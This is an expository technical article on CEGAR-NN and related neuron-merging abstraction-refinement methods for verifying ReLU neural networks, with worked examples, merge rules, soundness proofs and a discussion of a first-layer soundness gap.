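# CEGAR-NN and related neuron-merging methods for verifying neural networks

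## Verifying a neural network by checking a smaller one

Neural network verification proves mathematically how a trained network behaves on every input in a given range, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. In the worst case, the computing time for a proof grows exponentially with the number of neurons. One way to reduce this time is to build a smaller network whose output is never below the original's and verify that instead. If the smaller network's output stays under a safety threshold, so does the original's. If it goes over, the result may be a false alarm, so the method restores some of the detail it removed and tries again.

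*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) introduced CEGAR-NN, which shrinks a network by merging neurons that affect the output in the same way. NARv, residual reasoning, CLEVEREST, CEGARETTE and ARVerifier later built on it, each changing one or more of its parts.

### Networks and queries

These methods apply to feedforward ReLU networks. The neurons sit in layers: an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. A hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called its bias, and passes the result through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In matrix form the values of hidden layer i are

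V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where W_i holds the weights and B_i the biases. The output layer computes a weighted sum without the ReLU. A neuron is active on an input if its sum is positive, so that the value passes through unchanged, and inactive if the sum is negative and the neuron outputs 0.

Elboher and colleagues give a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, two hidden neurons v₁ = ReLU(x) and v₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output y = v₁ + 2v₂. For x = 3, v₁ and v₂ are 3 and 0, so y = 3. For x = −1, they are 0 and 1, so y = 2.

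A verification query is a triple (N, P, Q), where N is the network, P is a set of linear constraints on the input, and Q is a condition on the output. The verifier must determine whether some input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. By convention, Q describes the unwanted behaviour, so the property holds if the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and fails if it is satisfiable (SAT). For example, suppose P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 3 in the small network, where y equals x for positive inputs and −2x for negative ones. If Q is y > 2.5, the query is SAT because x = 3 gives y = 3, which is a counterexample to the claim that y never exceeds 2.5. If Q is y > 4, the query is UNSAT because y is at most 3 on this range. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it settles every query given enough time.

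### Properties over several outputs

Most networks of practical interest have more than one output. ACAS Xu, a benchmark used throughout this literature, is a family of 45 networks for steering unmanned aircraft away from collisions. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe each network as having five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right), and the network selects the advisory with the lowest score. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB, and their designers meant them to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. One desired property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, which depends on how one output compares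 with the other four.

Robustness queries, which check whether any input within a distance δ of a given input x₀ changes the network's decision, have the same form. For ACAS Xu, Elboher and colleagues take a point x₀ where advisory i clearly beats the runner-up j, and look for an x with every coordinate within δ of x₀ and y_j ≤ y_i. The other common source of robustness queries is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. These queries check whether changing each pixel by at most δ can make a classifier read a different digit. A violation occurs if any of the nine wrong digits wins, so the unwanted behaviour is expressed as nine conditions joined by "or". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the annual contest between verifiers encodes robustness this way.

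A few extra neurons turn such a condition into a threshold on a single output. Suppose Q is "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃". Elboher and colleagues add two ReLU neurons and a new output:

t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁), t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃), z = t₁ + t₂.

Neither t₁ nor t₂ can be negative, so z > 0 exactly when at least one of the two inequalities holds. With outputs (5, 3, 1), t₁ = 0 and t₂ = 2, so z = 2 and the condition holds because y₂ > y₃. With outputs (5, 3, 4), t₁, t₂ and z are all 0. An "and" requires the minimum of the two differences instead of the sum of t₁ and t₂. ReLU neurons can compute that too, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). For MNIST, the added neurons compute nine subtractions and one sum, which is negligible compared with the network itself. The merging methods can therefore assume that N has one output y and that Q has the form y > c for some constant c.

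Because the property compares a single output with a single threshold, only a higher output is worse, so an approximation that errs only upwards is safe.

### Why the cost grows with size

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding verification queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran it through the network, but they didn't show that a suitable input could always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU neuron is active or inactive. Once those guesses are fixed, every neuron computes a linear function, and the problem becomes a linear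 program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

Their argument also implies that the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has, if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs, which is the best theoretical reason for wanting fewer of them. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

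Translating logic puzzles into networks shows that verification is hard. The 3-SAT problem is to find true or false values for a set of variables so that every clause, such as "a or b or c", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when all are false, so one ReLU neuron can represent each clause. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Kaulen and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark based on this principle, in which a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs. Its purpose is to catch bugs in verifiers, since the right answer is known in advance.

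A complete verifier can't guess whether a ReLU neuron is active or inactive, so it tries each possibility in turn, which is called a case split. A network with n ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of states. For one ACAS Xu network, that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no verifier could check that many. Complete verifiers are usable in practice because many neurons turn out to have only one possible state, and bound propagation takes the least computation to find them.

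Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. The upper limit of a weighted sum takes the upper limit of every term with a positive weight and the lower limit of every term with a negative weight; the lower limit does the reverse. In the small network above, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 3:

- The sum entering v₁ is x, which lies in [−1, 3], so after the ReLU v₁ lies in [0, 3].
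- The sum entering v₂ is −x, which lies in [−3, 1], so v₂ lies in [0, 1].
- The output y = v₁ + 2v₂ therefore lies in [0, 3 + 2·1] = [0, 5].

This proves that y never exceeds 6, but not that y never exceeds 4, which is also true. The limits are loose because v₁ reaches 3 only at x = 3 and v₂ reaches 1 only at x = −1, and interval arithmetic ignores how the two are related.

A case split on v₁ recovers it. If v₁ is active, then x lies in [0, 3], the sum entering v₂ is never positive, and y lies in [0, 3]. If v₁ is inactive, x lies in [−1, 0] and y lies in [0, 2]. In both cases y stays below 4, so the query is UNSAT. Splitting on v₁ also fixes the state of v₂, so only two cases need checking instead of four.

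Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLU neurons in an ACAS Xu network fixed all the others. Their solver, Reluplex, delays splitting for as long as it can. In a comparison on eight simple queries, Reluplex solved all eight, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three within a second each and reached the four-hour limit on the other five. Gurobi's logs showed that it timed out whenever a query required case splits. Reluplex could also be slow. For one property, it needed 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of computing time in total across 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four.

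Verifiers have since become much faster. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu queries, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The ACAS Xu networks are also small by current standards, with about 13,000 parameters each, compared with 138 million for the largest network in the competition. Faster tools raise the network size at which exponential growth becomes a problem, but they do not eliminate that growth.

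### Abstraction and refinement

The idea of proving properties of a simplified system and adding detail only when needed comes from model checking, which exhaustively analyzes hardware and software designs as systems of states and transitions. Model checking is difficult because the number of states multiplies with every variable in the design. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated a way around this problem in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, and the method is now usually called CEGAR.

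Their method simplifies a design by grouping its states. The simplified system can move from one group to another if at least one state in the first can move to a state in the second. It therefore keeps every behaviour of the design and may add others. If no behaviour of the simplified system violates the specification, no behaviour of the design does either. However, a counterexample in the simplified system may be spurious, meaning that it matches no behaviour of the design.

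Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that runs from red to green to yellow and back to red. The specification is that the light always returns to red. If green and yellow are merged into a single state, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The simplified light can then stay on "go" forever, which violates the specification, but the real light cannot. The method uses this spurious counterexample to decide how to split the merged state. Finding the split that keeps the simplified system as small as possible is NP-hard, so they use a fast procedure that finds a good one. They tried the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit storage elements) that two existing model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, it found a subtle error.

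In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella applied counterexample-guided abstraction refinement to neural networks. Their networks used the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) instead of the ReLU, and they simplified this function. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so the function rises by at most p/4 over any interval of length p. Pulina and Tacchella could therefore cover the curve with boxes p wide and p/4 high, and let the simplified neuron take any value inside the box for its input. The simplified network allows every output of the original network, along with some that the original cannot produce. When a solver returned a spurious counterexample, their tool divided p by 1.1 and tried again. This shrank all the boxes equally, wherever the error arose, so the counterexample triggered the refinement but did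 not guide it.

Their test case was a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from its six joint angles. They wanted to guarantee that the prediction stays within 0.35 metres of the centre, but the tightest range they could prove was 0.575 metres. Greater precision also made the solver much slower. One query took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005, which is a strong argument for starting coarse. The network had only three hidden neurons, and Elboher and colleagues say the approach can handle only a few dozen. It scales poorly because the boxes simplify what each neuron does without reducing the number of neurons.

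CEGAR-NN simplifies the network itself. From N it builds a smaller network N′ with the same inputs and a single output such that

N(x) ≤ N′(x) for every input x that P allows.

Such an N′ is an over-approximation of N. If a verifier finds the query (N′, P, y > c) UNSAT, then N′(x) ≤ c for every allowed x. Hence N(x) ≤ N′(x) ≤ c, and the original query is also UNSAT. But if N′(x) > c for some allowed x, N(x) may be on either side of c. Finding out requires evaluating N at that x, which takes a single pass through the network.

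The loop that results has five steps:

1. Build an over-approximation N′ of N.
2. Give the query (N′, P, Q) to an existing verifier, the backend.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, report UNSAT for N and stop.
4. If the answer is SAT with a counterexample x, compute N(x). If N(x) > c, the counterexample is genuine: report SAT and stop.
5. Otherwise x is spurious. Refine N′ into a somewhat larger network that is closer to N, and return to step 2.

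*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows each outcome. N has one input x, two hidden neurons ReLU(10x) and ReLU(x), and the output 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), which is 34x for positive x. Merging the two hidden neurons gives N′ with the output 7·ReLU(10x), which is 70x for positive x. Let P be 20 ≤ x ≤ 21. Then the output of N ranges from 680 to 714, and the output of N′ ranges from 1,400 to 1,470.

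With c = 1,500, the backend returns UNSAT for N′, which proves the property for N using half the hidden neurons. With c = 800, every allowed input is a counterexample for N′ but none is for N, so the loop has to refine, which in a network this small means going back to N itself. With c = 700, the result depends on which counterexample the backend returns. If it returns x = 21, the violation is genuine because N(21) = 714. If it returns x = 20, the counterexample is spurious because N(20) = 680, even though the property fails at 21. A spurious counterexample therefore shows only that N satisfies the property at that one input, and the query remains open.

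The loop always terminates if the backend does. Each refinement undoes part of the simplification, so after finitely many rounds N′ is equivalent to N and spurious counterexamples become impossible. At that point, the backend has to solve the original query on top of all the failed attempts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that repeated refinement can make the process slower than verifying N directly. Whether the method saves time therefore depends on how much smaller N′ is when verifying it gives a usable answer, and on how many rounds that takes.

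The loop's speed, completeness and soundness also depend on its backend. Elboher and colleagues point out that an incomplete backend may be faster but can make the loop incomplete too. Likewise, an unsound backend can make the loop unsound, and Katz and colleagues concede that Reluplex does not strictly guarantee soundness because it uses floating-point arithmetic.

Three backends recur in the experiments on merging. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, combines a solver for linear constraints with case splits. Planet, which Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017, uses a logic solver to choose the states of the ReLU neurons and linear programming to check whether that choice is possible. Verinet, from Imperial College London, propagates bounds written as linear expressions in the inputs, which are tighter than plain intervals, and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose. Kaulen and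 colleagues included none of the three when they ranked seven tools in 2025. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN came first in that ranking.

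## How CEGAR-NN classifies and merges neurons

CEGAR-NN merges two neurons of a hidden layer at a time, but merging an arbitrary pair can lower the output.

In the network y = R(3x) − R(x), where R is ReLU, y equals 2x for positive x. If a single neuron replaces both and its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs, 1 + (−1) = 0, the merged network outputs 0 for every x, whatever the incoming weight is. The original outputs 2 at x = 1, so a verifier that checked the merged network would wrongly conclude that y never exceeds 1. The merge fails because the two neurons push the output in opposite directions. To keep y from falling, the new neuron's value would have to be at least R(3x) and at most R(x), which is impossible for positive x.

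In a deeper network, even one neuron can push the output both ways. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers:

a = R(3x₁ + x₂), b = R(x₁ + 2x₂)

p = R(2a − 3b), q = R(a + 2b)

y = p − q

At the input (1, 0), a = 3 and b = 1, so p = 3, q = 5 and y = −2. A small increase in a raises p twice as fast as q, so y rises. At (1, 1), a = 4 and b = 3, so the sum entering p is −1 and p is inactive. A small increase in a now raises only q, so y falls. Therefore, neither always raising a nor always lowering it is safe on both inputs.

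### Giving every neuron one direction

Elboher and colleagues solve this by first rewriting the network as a larger one that computes the same function, in which increasing any one hidden neuron's value can move the output in only one direction. The rewriting takes two passes.

The first pass separates outgoing weights by sign. It replaces each hidden neuron v with two copies, v⁺ and v⁻, which have the same incoming weights and bias as v and therefore the same value on every input. If v has an outgoing weight w to a neuron in the next layer, v⁺ has weight max(0, w) to that neuron and v⁻ has weight min(0, w). These two weights add up to w, so the next layer receives the same total as before. v⁺ is a pos neuron because all its nonzero outgoing weights are positive, and v⁻ is a neg neuron because all its nonzero outgoing weights are negative.

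In the example, a has outgoing weights 2 and 1. Its neg copy would have no outgoing weights and therefore no effect, so it can be left out. The neuron b has weight −3 to p and 2 to q, so it is split into b⁻, which leads only to p, and b⁺, which leads only to q. In the second hidden layer, p is already pos and q is already neg.

The second pass works backwards from the output, because whether increasing a neuron's value raises or lowers the output y depends on the neurons it feeds into. The output neuron is inc, since increasing its value raises the output. Once every neuron in a layer is either inc or dec, the pass splits each neuron in the preceding layer into two copies, one with the original's edges to inc neurons and the other with its edges to dec neurons. As in the first pass, both copies keep all the original's incoming weights.

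Each copy now has a single direction. ReLU never falls when its argument rises, so raising a pos neuron can only raise the neurons it leads to. If those are inc, the output cannot fall, and the pos neuron is inc as well. If they are dec, the output cannot rise, and the pos neuron is dec. A neg neuron lowers the neurons it leads to, so it is dec if they are inc and inc if they are dec. Every hidden neuron therefore ends up in one of four classes:

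| Class | Outgoing weights | Leads to | Members in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| pos, inc | positive | inc neurons | p, and the copy of a that leads to p |
| pos, dec | positive | dec neurons | b⁺, and the copy of a that leads to q |
| neg, inc | negative | dec neurons | none |
| neg, dec | negative | inc neurons | q and b⁻ |

If a₁ is the copy of a that leads to p and a₂ is the copy that leads to q, the rewritten network is

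p = R(2a₁ − 3b⁻), q = R(a₂ + 2b⁺), y = p − q.

p, q and y are unchanged because a₁ = a₂ = a and b⁺ = b⁻ = b on every input. However, a method can now adjust a₁ without changing a₂. Increasing a₁ never lowers y, and increasing a₂ never raises it.

Elboher and colleagues' formal definition of inc is slightly too strong because it requires the output to rise strictly whenever the neuron's value rises. At the input (1, 1), p is inactive, so a small increase in a₁ leaves y unchanged. Merging only requires that the output never falls when the neuron's value rises.

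### How much the network grows

Each of the two passes can at most double the number of hidden neurons, so that number grows by a factor of at most four. The input and output layers stay the same. A neuron needs all four copies only if it has both positive and negative weights to inc neurons and both positive and negative weights to dec neurons. In Elboher and colleagues' example, one neuron becomes three.

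The CEGAR-NN paper gives 1,200 as the number of hidden neurons in an ACAS Xu network after preprocessing, up from 300, but this is an upper limit. When the last hidden layer feeds directly into the single output y, which is inc, that layer has no "pos, dec" or "neg, inc" neurons, so each of its neurons needs at most two copies. The first five layers of 50 neurons can then grow to 200 each and the sixth to 100, for a total of 1,100.

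The extra neurons add no new behaviour at this stage, because all copies of a neuron have the same value and are active on the same inputs. But they add variables and constraints for the backend, and if every neuron is split into four, merging has to remove three quarters of the neurons just to get back to the original size. In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) show that the inc/dec distinction is enough on its own, so the network at most doubles in size.

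### The merge rule

CEGAR-NN merges two neurons only if they are in the same hidden layer and the same class. Suppose neurons j and k have incoming weights α_r and β_r from neuron r in the preceding layer, and outgoing weights γ_s and δ_s to neuron s in the next layer. The new neuron t that replaces them has these weights:

- Incoming from r: max(α_r, β_r) if j and k are inc, and min(α_r, β_r) if they are dec.
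- Outgoing to s: γ_s + δ_s, in all four classes.

The earlier example in which 3R(10x) + 4R(x) becomes 7R(10x) follows this rule, with max(10, 1) = 10 and 3 + 4 = 7.

In the network with the neurons a, b, p and q, the only pair in the first hidden layer that shares a class is a₂ and b⁺, which are both "pos, dec". Their incoming weights are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the minimum rule gives the new neuron the weights (1, 1). Its outgoing weight to q is 1 + 2 = 3. The merged network is

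t = R(x₁ + x₂), p = R(2a₁ − 3b⁻), q = R(3t), y = p − q.

At (1, 0), t = 1 and q falls from 5 to 3, so y rises from −2 to 0. At (1, 1), t = 2 and q falls from 10 to 6, so y rises from −10 to −6. The output is higher on both inputs, as it should be. However, the first hidden layer now has three neurons, up from two in the original, and no more can be merged. The method helps only in layers much wider than this one.

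### Why the output cannot fall

Elboher and colleagues leave out the proof for lack of space, but it is short. Let j and k be inc neurons, let u_r be the value of neuron r in the preceding layer, and suppose for now that no u_r is negative.

1. The new neuron t is at least as high as j and k. For every r, max(α_r, β_r)·u_r ≥ α_r·u_r, because multiplying by a non-negative number preserves the inequality. Adding up over all r shows that the sum entering t is at least the sum entering j. ReLU preserves this order, so t ≥ j. The same argument gives t ≥ k.
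2. The neurons in the next layer move in the right direction. In the original network, j and k contribute γ_s·j + δ_s·k to the sum entering neuron s. In the merged network, t contributes (γ_s + δ_s)·t. The difference is γ_s(t − j) + δ_s(t − k), and neither bracket is negative. If j and k are pos, the weights are positive and lead to inc neurons, which rise or stay the same. If j and k are neg, the weights are negative and lead to dec neurons, which fall or stay the same.
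3. The output does not fall. The changes in the next layer can be made one neuron at a time. Raising an inc neuron never lowers the output, and neither does lowering a dec neuron. Hence N(x) ≤ N′(x).

When j and k are dec neurons, the minimum makes t no higher than either, so neither bracket in step 2 is positive. Positive weights then lower dec neurons and negative weights raise inc neurons, so the output again cannot fall.

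Each merge removes one neuron, so the rule has to work repeatedly, and each merge must preserve the neurons' classes. The merged neuron t has the same class as j and k because its outgoing weights are sums of weights with the same sign that lead to the same kind of neuron. The neurons in the preceding layer also keep their classes. For each of these neurons, all nonzero weights to inc neurons have the same sign, and the same is true of its weights to dec neurons. Taking the maximum or minimum of such weights therefore never turns a positive weight into a negative one, or the reverse.

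The order of merging within one layer makes no difference, because the merged neuron's weights depend only on which neurons are in the group. Its incoming weight from each source is the largest in the group, or the smallest for dec neurons, and its outgoing weights are the sums of the group's outgoing weights. Liu and colleagues found that the order can matter across adjacent layers.

### A worked example

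Elboher and colleagues illustrate the rule with three "pos, inc" neurons that read two values, x₁ and x₂:

v₁ = R(x₁ − 2x₂), v₂ = R(4x₁ − x₂), v₃ = R(2x₁ − 3x₂).

The outgoing weights of v₁ and v₂ add up to 8, and that of v₃ is 4. Merging v₁ and v₂ takes the larger weight from each source, max(1, 4) = 4 and max(−2, −1) = −1, which gives

y = 8R(4x₁ − x₂) + 4R(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Merging v₃ into the new neuron leaves its incoming weights unchanged, since max(4, 2) = 4 and max(−1, −3) = −1. Only the outgoing weight changes, to 8 + 4 = 12:

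y = 12R(4x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 0), the second merge raises the output from 8·4 + 4·2 = 40 to 12·4 = 48. The output rises by 8 because the merge replaces v₃'s value of 2 with 4, and v₃ has an outgoing weight of 4. The first merge also raised the output at this input, by 3 for each unit of v₁'s outgoing weight, because it replaced v₁'s value of 1 with 4. At (0, 1), all three neurons are inactive before and after the merges, so the merges don't change the output.

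The sum 4x₁ − x₂ exceeds 2x₁ − 3x₂ by 2x₁ + 2x₂. The second merge is therefore safe when x₁ and x₂ are non-negative, but it can fail when either is negative. At (0, −1), for example, the output is 8·1 + 4·3 = 20 before the merge and 12·1 = 12 after it.

### The condition on incoming values

Elboher and colleagues rule this case out only in the caption to their figure, noting that x₁ and x₂ are outputs of ReLU neurons and so cannot be negative. They state generally that merging never lowers the output for any input x or hidden layer, without including this condition.

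The condition always holds from the second hidden layer onwards, because those layers read only ReLU outputs. The first hidden layer reads the network's inputs, which may be negative. A network with one input shows what can go wrong:

y = R(x) + R(−x).

This is the absolute value of x. Both hidden neurons are "pos, inc", so the rule allows them to merge. The new incoming weight is max(1, −1) = 1 and the new outgoing weight is 2, so the merged network outputs 2R(x). Suppose the query is whether y can exceed 0.5 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 0. The merged network outputs 0 throughout this range, so the backend returns UNSAT and the loop wrongly reports that y never exceeds 0.5, although the original network outputs 1 at x = −1. The first step of the proof fails here because multiplying 1 ≥ −1 by a negative x reverses the inequality.

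Such an error can only produce false UNSAT answers, since the loop checks every counterexample on the original network. But no later step checks an UNSAT answer, which the user relies on as a guarantee.

The papers that build on CEGAR-NN treat the condition differently. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, use it explicitly to prove that a merged inc neuron can be negative before its ReLU only if at least one of the neurons it replaced is negative too. They justify it by noting that the incoming values are ReLU outputs, which again leaves out the first hidden layer. Liu and colleagues state that merging is sound for each input x, but the absolute-value network is a counterexample to this too. Cohen and colleagues give an example that merges two neurons that receive the network's input directly, which is safe because the input lies between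 20 and 21.

Whether the benchmarks meet this condition depends on how their inputs are scaled. MNIST pixel values start at 0, so the inputs are non-negative unless the query lets a perturbation push a black pixel below 0. Liu and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu inputs as normalized sensor data. Normalizing often means centring each quantity on its mean, which makes some values negative. The CEGAR-NN paper describes no adjustment for this. It allows merging in any hidden layer and says that merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each, so the first can be merged too. Whether the method as run on ACAS Xu was sound therefore depends on how the implementation treated the first hidden layer, which the paper does not specify.

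### Repairing the first hidden layer

The condition is easy to restore if the query gives each input a lower limit, as robustness queries do. Let ℓ_r be the lower limit of input x_r, and replace x_r with x′_r = x_r − ℓ_r, which is never negative. A neuron with incoming weights α_r and bias B then computes

Σ α_r x_r + B = Σ α_r x′_r + (B + Σ α_r ℓ_r).

Only the bias changes. The network computes the same function of the original inputs, and every value that enters the first hidden layer is now non-negative.

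The shift creates biases even in a network that had none, so merging needs a rule for them. Elboher and colleagues assume that all biases are 0. Liu and colleagues keep the larger bias when merging two inc neurons and the smaller one when merging two dec neurons. The proof above covers this rule because a bias acts like the weight from an extra neuron whose value is always 1, which is nonnegative. In Liu and colleagues' example, two inc neurons with biases 1 and 2 and outgoing weights 2 and 1 become one neuron with bias 2 and outgoing weight 3, and the output at the input (1, 1) rises from 5 to 15.

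For the absolute-value network with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the shifted input is x′ = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 2. The two neurons become R(x′ − 1) and R(−x′ + 1). Merging them gives the incoming weight max(1, −1) = 1, the bias max(−1, 1) = 1 and the outgoing weight 2, so the merged network outputs

2R(x′ + 1) = 2R(x + 2).

The merged network outputs 2, 4 and 6 at x = −1, 0 and 1, where the original outputs 1, 0 and 1. The merge is now sound on the whole range, but loose. A carelessly chosen lower limit would make it far looser. If the shift used ℓ = −10 instead of −1, the merged network would output 2R(x + 20).

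In the general formula for two inc neurons, the sum entering the merged neuron is the larger of the two original sums when every input x_r is at its lower limit ℓ_r, plus max(α_r, β_r)·(x_r − ℓ_r) for each input. The merged sum therefore increases with each input at the larger of the two original slopes, and the further the inputs can rise above their lower limits, the larger the error can be. In a robustness query with a small δ, each input is at most 2δ above its lower limit, so these added terms are small.

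The other simple repair is to leave the first hidden layer unmerged. That layer then needs no preprocessing either, because splitting works backwards through the network and the later layers do not depend on the classes in the first. An ACAS Xu network would then have 50 neurons in the first hidden layer and at most four in each of the other five, for a total of at most 70 hidden neurons.

### Merging as far as possible

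Any two neurons in the same layer and class can be merged, so merging can continue until each layer has at most one neuron per class. There are four classes, so each hidden layer ends up with at most four neurons, however wide it was. Elboher and colleagues call this abstraction to saturation. It reduces the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network to at most 24 neurons in total, or 22 if the last hidden layer leads directly to y and has only two classes. Twenty-four ReLU neurons have 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations of active and inactive states, compared with 2³⁰⁰ in the original network.

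The limit depends on depth but not on width, so wide networks lose the most neurons. They can also lose the most accuracy. Suppose a layer has n neurons that each pass on a different non-negative value, so that vᵢ = R(uᵢ), and the output is their sum, u₁ + … + u_n. Each neuron has an incoming weight of 1 from its own source and 0 from the others. The maximum rule gives the merged neuron a weight of 1 from every source, so its value is u₁ + … + u_n. Its outgoing weight is n, so the merged network outputs n times the correct value.

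In that example, the merged neuron has the largest weight from every source, although no original neuron had more than one of these weights. Merging neurons with similar incoming weights loses much less accuracy, and merging neurons with identical incoming weights and biases loses none, because γR(z) + δR(z) = (γ + δ)R(z). The smaller network's accuracy therefore depends on which pairs merge and how early merging stops, and CEGAR-NN uses heuristics to choose both.

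## How CEGAR-NN refines and what its experiments found

The more neurons CEGAR-NN merges, the faster the backend can check the resulting network, but the more likely the backend is to return a spurious counterexample. Elboher and colleagues propose two rules for when to stop merging, one for which neurons to merge first, and one for which neuron to restore after a spurious counterexample.

None of these rules affects soundness. Any grouping of neurons from the same layer and class gives an over-approximation if the values entering that layer are non-negative. A poor choice therefore slows verification but cannot produce a false proof.

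### Building the first network

Abstraction to saturation leaves at most one neuron per class in each layer. It does not take the query into account and relies on refinement to reach the right level of detail.

Indicator-guided abstraction uses sample inputs to stop merging earlier. Before merging, it picks a finite set of inputs that P allows, either at random or to cover the input range. After each merge, it evaluates the smaller network on all of them and stops if the output exceeds c on any one. Evaluating a network is much quicker than verifying it, so this is a quick way to check whether merging has gone too far. If a sampled input violates the property on the smaller network, a complete backend cannot return UNSAT, but if none does, another input might still violate it.

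Every merge removes one neuron, so Elboher and colleagues look for the pair whose merger loses the least accuracy. For each pair of neurons in the same layer and class, they find the largest difference between the two neurons' incoming weights from the same source. They merge the pair for which this difference is smallest, because merging neurons with similar incoming weights loses little accuracy.

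The three "pos, inc" neurons from the earlier worked example show how this works. With their individual outgoing weights, the network is

y = 5R(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3R(4x₁ − x₂) + 4R(2x₁ − 3x₂),

and its output at (1, 0) is 5 + 12 + 8 = 25. There are three possible first merges:

| Pair | Difference in weight from x₁ | Difference in weight from x₂ | Largest difference | Output at (1, 0) after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
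| v₁ and v₂ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| v₁ and v₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| v₂ and v₃ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33 |

The rule selects v₁ and v₃, and merging them also raises the output least at this input. But the rule doesn't take outgoing weights into account, and these multiply any error in a neuron's value. If v₁ had an outgoing weight of 50 instead of 5, the rule would still select v₁ and v₃, even though merging them would raise the output at (1, 0) by 50 and merging v₂ and v₃ would raise it by only 8.

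An ACAS Xu layer that preprocessing has enlarged to 200 neurons, with 50 in each class, has 4,900 pairs to compare before the first merge. Elboher and colleagues report that the comparisons took negligible time compared with verification. They suggest comparing only a sample of the pairs if this step became a bottleneck.

The choice of which pairs to merge matters mainly for indicator-guided abstraction, because abstraction to saturation merges all neurons of a class in a layer into one group, whichever pair merges first.

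To see how the stopping rule and the pair rule work together, suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, that the query asks whether y can exceed 35, and that (1, 0) is the only sampled input. The first merge combines v₁ and v₃ and gives

9R(2x₁ − 2x₂) + 3R(4x₁ − x₂).

Its output at (1, 0) is 30, so merging continues. Adding v₂ to the group gives 12R(4x₁ − x₂), whose output at (1, 0) is 48, and merging stops.

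The published procedure does not undo this last merge. Unless it has reached saturation without a violation, it therefore returns a network that violates the property on at least one sampled input, and a complete backend must return SAT in the first round. In the example, undoing the last merge would have been enough for the backend to return UNSAT in the first round, because the two-neuron network never exceeds 30 on this range.

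### Choosing which neuron to split off

When a counterexample x is spurious, CEGAR-NN takes one original neuron out of a merged group. It keeps a record of which original neurons each merged neuron replaces, and it uses the original weights to recompute both parts. The refined network N″ lies between the other two:

N(x) ≤ N″(x) ≤ N′(x) for every allowed x.

The counterexample helps to determine which neuron to take out. Let v be an original neuron, v̄ the merged neuron that replaces it, and u a neuron in the preceding layer. The edge from u to v gets the score

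|w(u, v) − w̄(u, v̄)| · |v(x) − v̄(x)|,

where w is the weight in the original network and w̄ the weight in the merged one. The first factor measures how much merging changed the weight, and the second how much it changed the neuron's value on this particular input. CEGAR-NN finds the edge with the highest score in the whole network and splits off the neuron it leads to.

Elboher and colleagues apply this to the fully merged network 12R(4x₁ − x₂) with the spurious counterexample (1, 0). On this input, v₁, v₂ and v₃ have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4.

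| Neuron | Largest weight difference | Value difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| v₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₃ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The highest score is 9, so v₁ becomes a separate neuron again and v₂ and v₃ stay merged:

y = 5R(x₁ − 2x₂) + 7R(4x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 0) the output falls from 48 to 33. Since 33 is also the maximum output when x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the backend now returns UNSAT for the threshold of 35.

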